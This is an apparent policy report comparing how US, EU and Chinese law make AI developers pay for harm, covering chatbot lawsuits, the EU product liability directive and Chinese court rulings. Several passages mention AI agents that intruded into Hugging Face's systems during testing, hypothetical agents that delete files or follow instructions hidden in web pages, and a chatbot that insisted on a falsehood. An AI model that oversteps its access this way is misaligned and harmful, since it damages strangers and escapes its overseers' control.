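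Coordinated proceedings make expensive evidence affordable by spreading its cost across many cases. Suppose each case costs $250,000 to bring, and proving how the developer trained its model costs another $3 million. No lawyer would spend that much on one case with an expected fee of $600,000. Twelve such cases would cost $6 million in total and have expected fees of $7.2 million. If an AI agent harms only one company, in an unusual way, that company has no other plaintiffs to share the cost with.

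Juries often decide both whether the company is liable and how much it pays, which makes the result hard to predict. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts recent verdicts against social media companies at $375 million. Juries can add punitive damages if the company did something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as consciously ignoring a danger. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that these should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. Even at about the highest ratio this allows, nine to one, punitive damages can't fully restore the company's incentive to prevent harm if it avoids paying in more than nine out of ten cases.

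### The private suits against developers

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 12 suits against OpenAI be coordinated as the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order is procedural and does not decide whether the claims are valid.

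Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI by June 2026, and others have followed. In July a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice had led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that brings suits against technology companies, announced one suit over the death of a 15-year-old and two suits by adults who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. It expects all three to join the coordinated proceeding. On 4 November a family sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026).

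Nearly all of these plaintiffs are users or their relatives, and tort law already recognises their kinds of injury. If they win, developers will have more reason to make chatbots safer for vulnerable people. The effect on agents that harm strangers would be less direct, though a ruling that model behaviour counts as product design would help those victims too. But Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that interim victories like Garcia's could give plaintiffs false hope.

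### What the states claim

State attorneys general sue mainly under consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. A tort plaintiff has to prove an injury and its cause, but a state can often win penalties by proving that a company misled consumers, even if it can't show that any particular person was hurt. These penalties depend on the number of violations, while tort damages depend on the size of the loss.

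On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and adequately tested. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation can count as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. Florida also brings tort claims for negligence, gross negligence and defective design, argues the design claim under both tests for defective design, and reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

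On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also raise the danger of agents committing computer crimes, citing OpenAI's disclosures about Hugging Face. Bernard and Hendrix describe only Iowa's suit as having a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In August, Iowa's attorney general had led 15 states in a letter about the Hugging Face intrusion, complaining that OpenAI hadn't made sure its test environment was isolated.

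A company can avoid a deception claim by improving its safety or by promising less. Promising less is much cheaper, so these suits may change marketing more than testing. Iowa's count could affect testing more directly because it concerns the testing itself. Florida also alleges that offering ChatGPT without adequate testing was unconscionable, whatever the company said about it. But Florida's law applies to "trade or commerce", which includes advertising, offering and distributing a product. A developer could argue that an internal test is none of these. If judges agreed, other states with similar wording would struggle to use their laws against an accident in the laboratory.

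### What the Hugging Face intrusion would cost

Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Negligence and product claims would probably fail because the loss was financial and OpenAI was only testing the agents. California's computer crime law is more promising because it lets a victim recover the cost of checking its systems, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If Hugging Face had a 20% chance of winning the full $2 million, OpenAI's expected liability would be $400,000, or less if Hugging Face might not sue.

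Punitive damages at nine times the loss would bring an award to $20 million. Penalties might be similar in size. At Florida's rate of $10,000 per violation, counting each of about 700 agents as one violation would give $7 million, although Florida sued before the intrusion and a court might not count that way. The total could be far higher if the states persuade courts that the intrusion disproves OpenAI's safety claims to millions of users. OpenAI also has to pay lawyers to handle several investigations. In August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena. The 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Those records could eventually reveal why staff let the tests continue after the first warnings.

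Those tests could have continued only if OpenAI thought they were worth the risk, and an expected payment of $400,000 would hardly change that judgement if a pause would delay a valuable model by several weeks. The calculation would change if the agents had attacked a hospital and a patient had died. The family could claim for a physical injury, contingency-fee lawyers would want the case, and a jury that heard about the earlier warnings might award tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI couldn't know beforehand which computers its agents would reach, so under these rules much of tort law's incentive to contain them comes from the small chance that they physically hurt someone.

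## How EU law turns AI harm into a cost for developers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its developer strictly liable for defects. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software, and American courts are still working out whether an AI model is a product. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law, so victims will sue under German or Croatian law, for example. The states can't make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it.

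### Which products and countries the rules cover

The new rules apply to products that first go on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products released on that day outside both the old rules and the new ones. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

A model released in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2028, but it should come under the new ones if its developer substantially modifies it. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the model's performance or purpose in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and makes the model more dangerous. Software updates and continuous learning can count. Giving an old chatbot the ability to make payments would probably qualify, but correcting its spelling would not.

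Many member states are late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Sweden's parliament scheduled a vote for 25 November on a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

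These delays can weaken the incentive. A victim can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, although courts have to read existing national law in line with the directive where the national law's wording allows. The victim may also be able to claim compensation from a state that missed the deadline, in which case taxpayers pay for the harm instead of the developer.

### What victims can claim for

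Developers count as manufacturers under the directive, whether users install the software or reach it over the internet. However, information alone is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also information, but this argument would be much weaker for an agent that deletes files or turns off equipment.

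Only individuals can claim, but they don't have to be customers. They can recover losses from death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

| What an AI agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Turns off ventilation and poisons a tenant | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
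| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Deletes a self-employed designer's client files | No, because the designer uses them for work |
| Takes a shop's payment system offline | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Empties a stranger's bank account | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Copies someone's private messages | No, though data protection law may provide compensation |

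According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the same distinction applies to companies that sell an agent under their own brand, which are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Weil's phishing victims would therefore probably have no claim under the directive. The directive makes developers pay more reliably for injuries, a kind of harm American tort law already recognises, and leaves theft and business interruption to national law.

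The new directive also makes producers liable for the first €500 of property damage, which claimants used to bear, and forbids member states from capping a producer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect. Germany had set such a cap at €85 million. Because every copy of an AI model can share the same flaw, a developer whose model caused €500 million of injuries would have owed at most 17% of that amount under Germany's old product liability act.

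### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the other products it will work with, its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that its agent acted on its own.

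Under EU law, a developer can't make a dangerous agent legally safe just by listing its risks in a warning. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and a defective agent follows them, the criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim. US law is less favourable to victims because a developer can try to blame the person who misused its model.

The test doesn't require a plaintiff to describe a safer design, but courts may still want one. In a 2009 case about car airbags that had inflated without a crash, Germany's highest civil court asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable for the manufacturer to adopt. Asking the same question about AI would be much like the American comparison of risks and benefits. Liability for design defects in Europe could then become more like negligence, as it has in the United States.

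European courts can also find a product defective because others in the same production series were. The EU's highest court took this approach in 2015 to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators with an abnormally high risk of failure. If courts applied it to AI, one successful claim over a model could help everyone injured by the same version. A developer might answer that the model behaves differently in different settings.

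### Responsibility after release

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A developer can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It has control as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't require developers to supply them, but a developer that doesn't can have to pay for the resulting harm. If a user doesn't install an available update, the developer may avoid liability for harm the update would have prevented.

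An agent that runs on the developer's own servers remains under the developer's control, so courts would presumably judge it by what the public expects at the time of the accident. A developer might release a building-management agent in 2027, and by 2029 every competing agent might ask for approval before turning off safety equipment. The better products wouldn't prove on their own that the older one is defective, but people may have come to expect the approval step. The developer therefore has a reason to keep improving its agent, which the makers of 18-year-old planes didn't have.

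Victims have three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Starting the count then helps victims when nobody knows at first whose AI agent caused the harm. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but ordinary updates don't.

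### Getting evidence and proving the case

In many European countries, plaintiffs have had little access to defendants' documents. The directive lets a plaintiff with a plausible claim ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer might have to summarise its safety tests instead of handing over millions of log entries.

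National laws may differ on how companies must disclose evidence. The law firm Covington found that Denmark's draft let courts order a company to compile new documents. Finland's draft covered only how a company presents existing evidence, and it ruled out fines for refusing. Even without a fine, a developer that withholds evidence takes a risk, because the court must then presume that its product was defective.

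The plaintiff has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the court must also presume a defect in two other situations:

- The product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The second is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, but goes further than his milder version because the court has to draw the inference. Once the plaintiff has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

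Many AI cases will be less clear. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the plaintiff only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The plaintiff doesn't have to explain how the model works to qualify for this lower standard. For example, a tenant who lost €200,000 might be able to show a 60% probability that an agent's defect caused the loss. If national law normally required about 90%, the tenant would lose under the ordinary standard. But if the court accepted 60% as likely under the lower one, the developer would have to pay the €200,000 unless it could disprove the link.

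The directive doesn't give a figure for "likely" or define "excessively difficult". Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden used less demanding wording in their proposals, which may conflict with the ban on stricter national rules. Until courts settle these points, developers will find it hard to estimate their expected liability.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a developer doesn't have to pay if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence looks promising for AI companies because even experts often can't predict what a model will do.

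The development risk defence may help AI developers less than it seems. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court heard a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler said that no available test could reliably find every such crack, but the court refused the defence because the industry already knew that bottles could have them. AI developers likewise know that agents sometimes break rules, even if they can't tell when. A court could treat such rule-breaking as a known danger and allow the defence only for a new kind of failure.

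The defence also gets weaker over time. If researchers publish a way to detect a flaw while the developer still controls the agent, the developer can no longer argue that the flaw was undiscoverable. This gives developers a reason to follow safety research and retest their models, but it might also discourage them from publishing discoveries that would take the defence away.

Within certain limits, member states can choose whether to keep this defence. Finland has never had it and plans to continue without it. Covington lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as keeping it, in some cases with exceptions. Reed Smith mentions exceptions for genetic engineering products in Germany and some medicines in Hungary. A state could also remove the defence for a specific category such as AI agents, but it would have to justify this on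 public interest grounds and notify the Commission first.

### Deployers, importers and open-source models

When a company builds a product around someone else's AI model and the product harms someone, the victim can sue the manufacturer and, if the model was defective, the model's developer. Either may have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. The developer is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the manufacturer gave the developer. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but the contract can't limit what the victim recovers.

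As with medical implants, the cost of defending lawsuits may discourage developers from supplying small companies in risky industries. Congress let implant suppliers seek early dismissal from such lawsuits, but the directive has no equivalent provision.

If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, with an exception for some open-source models. Victims could therefore sue that representative, though a small one may not have enough money to pay for a large accident. If there is no importer or representative, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A seller can also be liable if it doesn't name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month of the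 victim's request.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer doesn't lose the exemption just by uploading a model to a public repository. If a company builds that model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects and the original developer is not.

Whether the open-source exemption applies is less clear when a large developer gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Januschewsky is not sure, but thinks a free tool on a company's website would probably not qualify, because the business context matters more than the price. Many models that anyone can download also have restrictive licences, so they may not count as open source.

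### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It would have left negligence law to the member states but made AI cases easier to prove. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any loss that national law recognises.

Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and presumed carelessness if a company refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had influenced the AI's behaviour. If a developer had carelessly skipped a test, for example, the victim wouldn't have had to prove that the test would have changed the AI's behaviour. The victim would still have had to prove the carelessness and that the AI's behaviour had caused the loss. For systems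 that were not high-risk, courts could have presumed the link between the carelessness and the AI's behaviour only if it was excessively difficult to prove.

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on it. The proposal needed approval from both the Parliament and the member states' governments. Some governments and companies thought the product liability directive and the AI Act were enough.

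As a result, each country's negligence law has to cover financial losses, harm to businesses and careless deployers without these presumptions. It also has to cover many accidents during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with agents have intensified the debate about responsibility before commercial release. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

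### How a breach of the AI Act can help a victim

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to damages, but a breach of it can help them in a product liability case. If the Act requires a system to keep logs and the developer didn't build in logging, the court may have to presume that the system was defective. The victim must show that the requirement was a safety rule meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred, so a failure to label an AI-generated picture wouldn't help someone injured by a ventilation system.

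A breach of the AI Act can serve as evidence of carelessness in a negligence case. In Germany, breaking a law can itself make a company liable if the company was at fault and the law exists to protect people like the victim, even if the loss is purely financial. It isn't settled which parts of the AI Act count as such laws.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing more of the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A victim could argue that this duty is a product safety requirement, while a developer would reply that it protects society as a whole. The requirements for high-risk systems are the clearest, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

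Cybersecurity law may provide more evidence. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a security flaw, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). If the flaw later injures someone, the warning could show when the company knew about it.

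### Collective actions, damages and legal costs

Since June 2023, EU law has let approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups of consumers. They can seek compensation or an injunction under about 70 EU laws, including the product liability rules and the AI Act, according to a guide on Mondaq, a legal information site. Businesses can't join as victims.

The effect of collective claims on developers depends on how people join them. If an AI agent deletes photographs belonging to 100,000 families and each has to spend €150 to recover them, the total loss is €15 million, but no family is likely to sue alone. Germany requires consumers to register for a collective claim. If 5% do so, the developer faces claims of €750,000. The Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out, so the developer could face claims for almost the full €15 million.

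European courts usually award much less than American ones. Judges set the damages in most cases, and most member states don't allow punitive damages. German courts use about €10,000 as a guide for the grief of a close relative, and their largest awards for pain and suffering are around €1 million. If the new presumptions gave a German family an 80% chance of recovering €100,000 for a child's death, the developer's expected liability would be €80,000. If an American family had a 30% chance of winning $5 million, it would be $1.5 million. The gap is smaller when a victim survives and needs lifelong care, because that care can cost millions and the health insurer that pays for it can often recover the money from the developer.

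In most of Europe, the losing side pays at least part of the winner's legal costs. Suppose that a faulty AI agent floods someone's flat, causing €20,000 of damage, and that each side would spend €10,000 on a lawsuit. If the loser pays all the costs, a claim with an 80% chance of success is worth €12,000 on average. If each side pays its own costs, as in the United States, the same claim is worth €6,000. With a 30% chance of success, the claimant would lose €8,000 on average under the European rule and €4,000 under the American one. The European rule therefore encourages small claims with strong evidence and discourages uncertain ones. Many European countries also restrict the contingency fees that would let a lawyer bear this risk.

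The directive makes developers more likely to have to pay for serious injuries but leaves the amounts low. It may therefore do more to prevent common accidents with clear evidence than rare, severe ones.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under EU law

The new directive can't apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, which took place in July 2026. A Paris-based company that suffered the same intrusion in 2027 couldn't claim under the directive either, because only individuals can claim and it doesn't cover copied data or the cost of staff time.

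An individual whose family photographs the agents had wiped would also have trouble winning a claim, because OpenAI could reply that it had never put its research model on the EU market. The directive also covers products that a company first uses in the EU as part of its business, even if it never sells them, which could include a model tested on European servers. It is less clear whether the directive covers a test in the United States whose agents reach computers in Europe.

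The Paris company would have to sue for negligence under national law. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, but that country may be hard to identify if the servers are in several countries. In France, anyone whose fault causes damage has to compensate for it, and the compensation can cover purely financial losses. The company could use OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after the July outage as evidence of fault.

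A German company would find it harder to recover its losses. Germany's general negligence rule protects health, property and similar rights, but does not cover purely financial losses. Taking over a server might count as interfering with property, but the cost of investigating copied data is more difficult to claim. The company could rely on the criminal ban on unauthorised access to data, but that ban covers only intentional acts, so the company would face the same question about what OpenAI knew as LASST does in California.

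If the French company had lost $2 million and had a 50% chance of proving its case, OpenAI's expected liability would be $1 million. That is more than the $400,000 in the American example, but OpenAI would owe no punitive damages. The withdrawn directive, like Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, would have helped a claimant more against a developer that had published less than OpenAI. Even then, the court could have ordered disclosure only for a high-risk system.

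## How Chinese law turns AI harm into a cost for developers

Chinese courts have so far treated chatbots as services, so victims usually have to prove that a company was at fault. EU law, by contrast, includes software in its definition of a product. As of early December 2026, China had no general AI law, and judges decided these cases under the Civil Code, in force since 2021, and some more specialised statutes. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued 24 articles of guidance on applying these laws, known as the Opinions (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026).

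### Fault, products and online services

Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault, whether negligent or deliberate, harms another person's rights or interests must compensate them. Strict liability applies only where a statute provides for it. The Opinions confirm that fault is the default for AI and list what judges should weigh, including how autonomous and transparent the system is, how much harm it could do, what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. These factors are similar to those in Hand's formula, except that the list doesn't mention the cost of precautions.

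Product liability is strict. The Product Quality Law defines a product as something a company has processed or manufactured for sale, and a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet a safety standard. A producer escapes liability if it never put the product into circulation, or if the science at the time of release could not have revealed the defect. Later discoveries don't remove this second defence, although they can in the EU. But under the Civil Code, a producer that learns of a defect after release must warn users or recall the product, and it must pay for any further harm its delay causes.

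The Civil Code also makes an online platform liable for its users' wrongs if it fails to act after the victim notifies it, or if it knew or should have known about them.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have also had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They must keep out content the state prohibits, label what their models generate, handle complaints and take effective steps to improve accuracy. The Interim Measures give victims no right to damages, but courts use them to judge whether a company took enough care.

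### The Hangzhou "hallucination" ruling

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan, alleging that the error had made him miss the chance to apply and spend money checking the facts. The fullest account is Zhejiang Legal News' *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

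The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that the promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding, because an AI is not a legal person and the developer had not used the chatbot to convey any promise of its own. A company that sets up an agent to make offers on its behalf might not have this defense.

The court then held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, so the user had to prove fault. It gave four reasons:

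- The service had no specific purpose and no workable quality standard against which anyone could inspect it.
- Its output was information, which is not normally highly dangerous.
- The provider could not sufficiently foresee or control what the model would generate.
- Strict liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the AI industry.

The first two reasons are much weaker for an agent that runs a building's ventilation, because it has a specific purpose, a customer can test it, and its mistakes can poison people. The third reason applies to almost any AI model, but it is a debatable reason to reject strict liability. A developer that can't predict each answer still usually knows more about the risk than anyone else.

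The law firm King & Wood Mallesons gives the most detailed account of the care the court required, in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Providers must strictly screen out illegal and harmful content. They must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them specifically when a question concerns someone's safety or property. They must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more accurate, with higher standards for services such as medical advice or emotional companionship. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in Zhejiang Legal News that a provider is at fault whenever its model generates illegal content, but only has to make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy.

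The developer had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures were enough. The user had also failed to prove any loss, or that the false answer had influenced his application. Neither side appealed.

A standard based on common industry practice gives developers no reason to invent better techniques. Weil predicted the same weakness in American courts. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, expects judges to keep working out what care is reasonable as the technology develops, and warns that strict liability at this stage could have a "chilling effect" on innovation. That argument is less convincing where victims rarely sue and courts award little. It would be a good one if developers' liability exceeded the harm they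 caused, or if outsiders received much of the benefit, as Ramakrishnan argues.

The court in Xiao's case reasoned that harming someone's property or reputation can be wrongful in itself, whereas causing a purely financial loss is wrongful only if the defendant broke a duty of care. It therefore did not reject the claim merely because the loss was financial. This approach gives victims of theft by an AI agent more scope to claim than the general American rule does.

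### False statements and copied pictures

The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held an AI provider liable in a reputation case for false information that its service had generated about an individual, but did not impose strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes what may be the same case, in which Baidu's AI had falsely reported that a lawyer had gone to prison and the court ordered an apology.

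The Hangzhou and Nanjing decisions are compatible because the Civil Code protects reputation more strongly than purely financial interests. Also, a notice that answers may be wrong helps the user who reads it, but not the person the answer accuses.

The Opinions have since limited this kind of liability. When generated content harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim sends a notice with preliminary evidence. Si Yanli, an official at the Supreme People's Court, explained that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every answer (Lv (2026), in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*).

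This rule rewards fast complaint handling more than accuracy. Suppose a chatbot falsely accuses 1,000 people a year, and 50 of them find out and complain. If the developer promptly blocks those answers, it will usually owe nothing. Halving the number of false accusations would save it only the work of handling about 25 complaints. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the court's judicial committee said companies "can't only profit without liability", and that judges may still hold a provider liable for ignoring an obvious wrong, even if nobody had notified it. A takedown rule does little when an agent empties a bank account, because the money is gone before the victim can complain. The ordinary fault rule would apply instead.

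The best-known copyright case concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A company's website let visitors create pictures with another company's AI model, and the holder of the Chinese rights found that the site would draw Ultraman on request. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the website's operator liable. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) explains that the court used the Interim Measures to define the operator's duties, which included a complaints system, warnings to users and labels on generated pictures. The court ordered the operator to block similar pictures, for instance with keyword filters, and to pay the rights holder 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 it had asked for.

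The operator deployed a model from an outside supplier, and the court did not accept that as an excuse. But the court refused to order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. The rights holder had not sued the developer, so the developer paid nothing. A deployer that expects to pay 10,000 yuan also has little reason to pay its supplier more for a better model.

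Later copyright rulings depended on what the platform had done. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable but not the platform, which had a complaints system and copyright terms in its user agreement, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, says courts have found platforms liable where users could upload Ultraman pictures to train their own models. Liang adds that courts expect more care from companies that have more control and earn more from the infringement.

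Developers that give their models away may get further protection. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that, under the Opinions, a court can find a company not liable for code it provides free and open source if it has publicly explained what the code does and its security risks. This encourages disclosure, but a developer could disclose a known danger instead of fixing it. The provision is in the Opinions' section on intellectual property, so it may not cover other kinds of harm.

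### How much one ruling guides the next

None of these rulings binds other courts, but the Supreme People's Court has several ways to make rulings more consistent. Its guiding cases carry the most weight, because lower courts have had to refer to them in similar disputes since 2010. In 2024 it also opened a database of reference cases. Judges search it before deciding a case and may follow the cases they find. The Hangzhou court published its ruling as a typical case, which is only persuasive. The judgment itself was not public when King & Wood Mallesons wrote about it in February 2026.

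The Opinions matter more than any of these rulings. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, they are a policy document rather than a formal judicial interpretation, so they create no new law but have considerable practical authority. They make fault the default, which gives the Hangzhou court's approach national backing. Developers can now be fairly sure that the fault rule will apply to a chatbot, but they know much less about how careful a court will expect them to be with an agent, since the published rulings concern text and pictures.

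### Assisted driving

Sun Haoliang, a law professor writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), reads the Opinions as applying product liability to AI built into a physical object, such as a self-driving car, and the fault rule to generative AI, which mainly produces information. To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. A ventilation agent that runs on a remote server is hard to classify because it can injure people but is not a physical object.

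Most driving systems on Chinese roads only assist the driver, who remains responsible. In a February 2026 guiding case, the Supreme People's Court endorsed the conviction of a man who had been drinking, switched on his car's assistance system, bypassed its safety checks and slept in the passenger seat (Caixin Global, *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026). The car had stopped in the road without hitting anyone.

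The Opinions also let a victim claim from both the carmaker and the driver if a defect in the car and a driver's mistake together cause an accident. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, describes crashes in which the system switched itself off a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control. Carmakers can no longer assume that this protects them from liability. Judges can also order carmakers to hand over complete driving records, and consumers can sue over exaggerated claims about what a system can do.

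In two earlier cases about automatic emergency braking, liability depended heavily on what the company had told its customers. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports that a court in Huaihua found a braking system defective because it fell short of the advertising, even though the manual said that it could not replace the driver. A court in Taizhou found no defect in a system that failed to detect certain objects, because the manual had clearly warned of this. As with American deception claims, a carmaker can therefore reduce its liability cheaply by promising less, but this does not protect a pedestrian who has never seen the manual.

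Pedestrians have an easier claim than most other third parties. The driver's compulsory insurance pays first, and the driver's side may owe up to 10% of the remaining loss even when it is not at fault. These rules give the carmaker a reason to improve its software only if a victim, driver or insurer then proves a defect.

A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027. A carmaker that breaches it will be much easier to sue, because the breach can itself count as a defect. In August 2026, China's legislature began considering a bill that would hold carmakers responsible for traffic violations committed while a car is driving itself.

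### Evidence and the size of awards

Chinese plaintiffs have nothing like American discovery and normally have to find their own evidence. A judge can, however, order the other side to produce a particular document and draw conclusions against that side if it refuses. The Opinions go further in copyright cases. Zhao explains that once the plaintiff shows that an AI generated something substantially similar to the protected work, a developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. For most other harm, the Opinions only direct judges to guide the parties in presenting evidence and to use technical experts. A rule like the one for copyright would be more helpful to someone whose money an AI agent has stolen.

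Awards are small. In the fake-review case (Jiang 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*), two AI providers had to pay a social media platform a total of 100,000 yuan for mass-producing posts. The main part of the damages for a death is generally 20 years of average urban income in the court's region, or about 1.08 million yuan ($160,000) at the 2024 national average. If a family has a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected liability is $80,000, compared with $1.5 million in the American example.

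Punitive damages raise these figures only in serious cases. The Civil Code allows them if a producer sold a product it knew was defective and the defect killed someone or seriously damaged their health. The consumer protection law has a similar rule for both goods and services, which allows up to twice the victim's losses on top of compensation. This rule could apply to a chatbot, but the victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the defect. The usual penalty for consumer fraud is three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, which is a small amount for a company that sells cheap subscriptions.

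Group suits rarely make up the difference. Victims can choose representatives to sue for them, but each victim has to register, and courts often prefer to hear the cases separately unless they involve securities fraud. Lawyers can't charge contingency fees in group suits. In individual suits, regulators limit these fees to 18% of the first million yuan, so a lawyer would earn at most about $28,000 from the death claim above.

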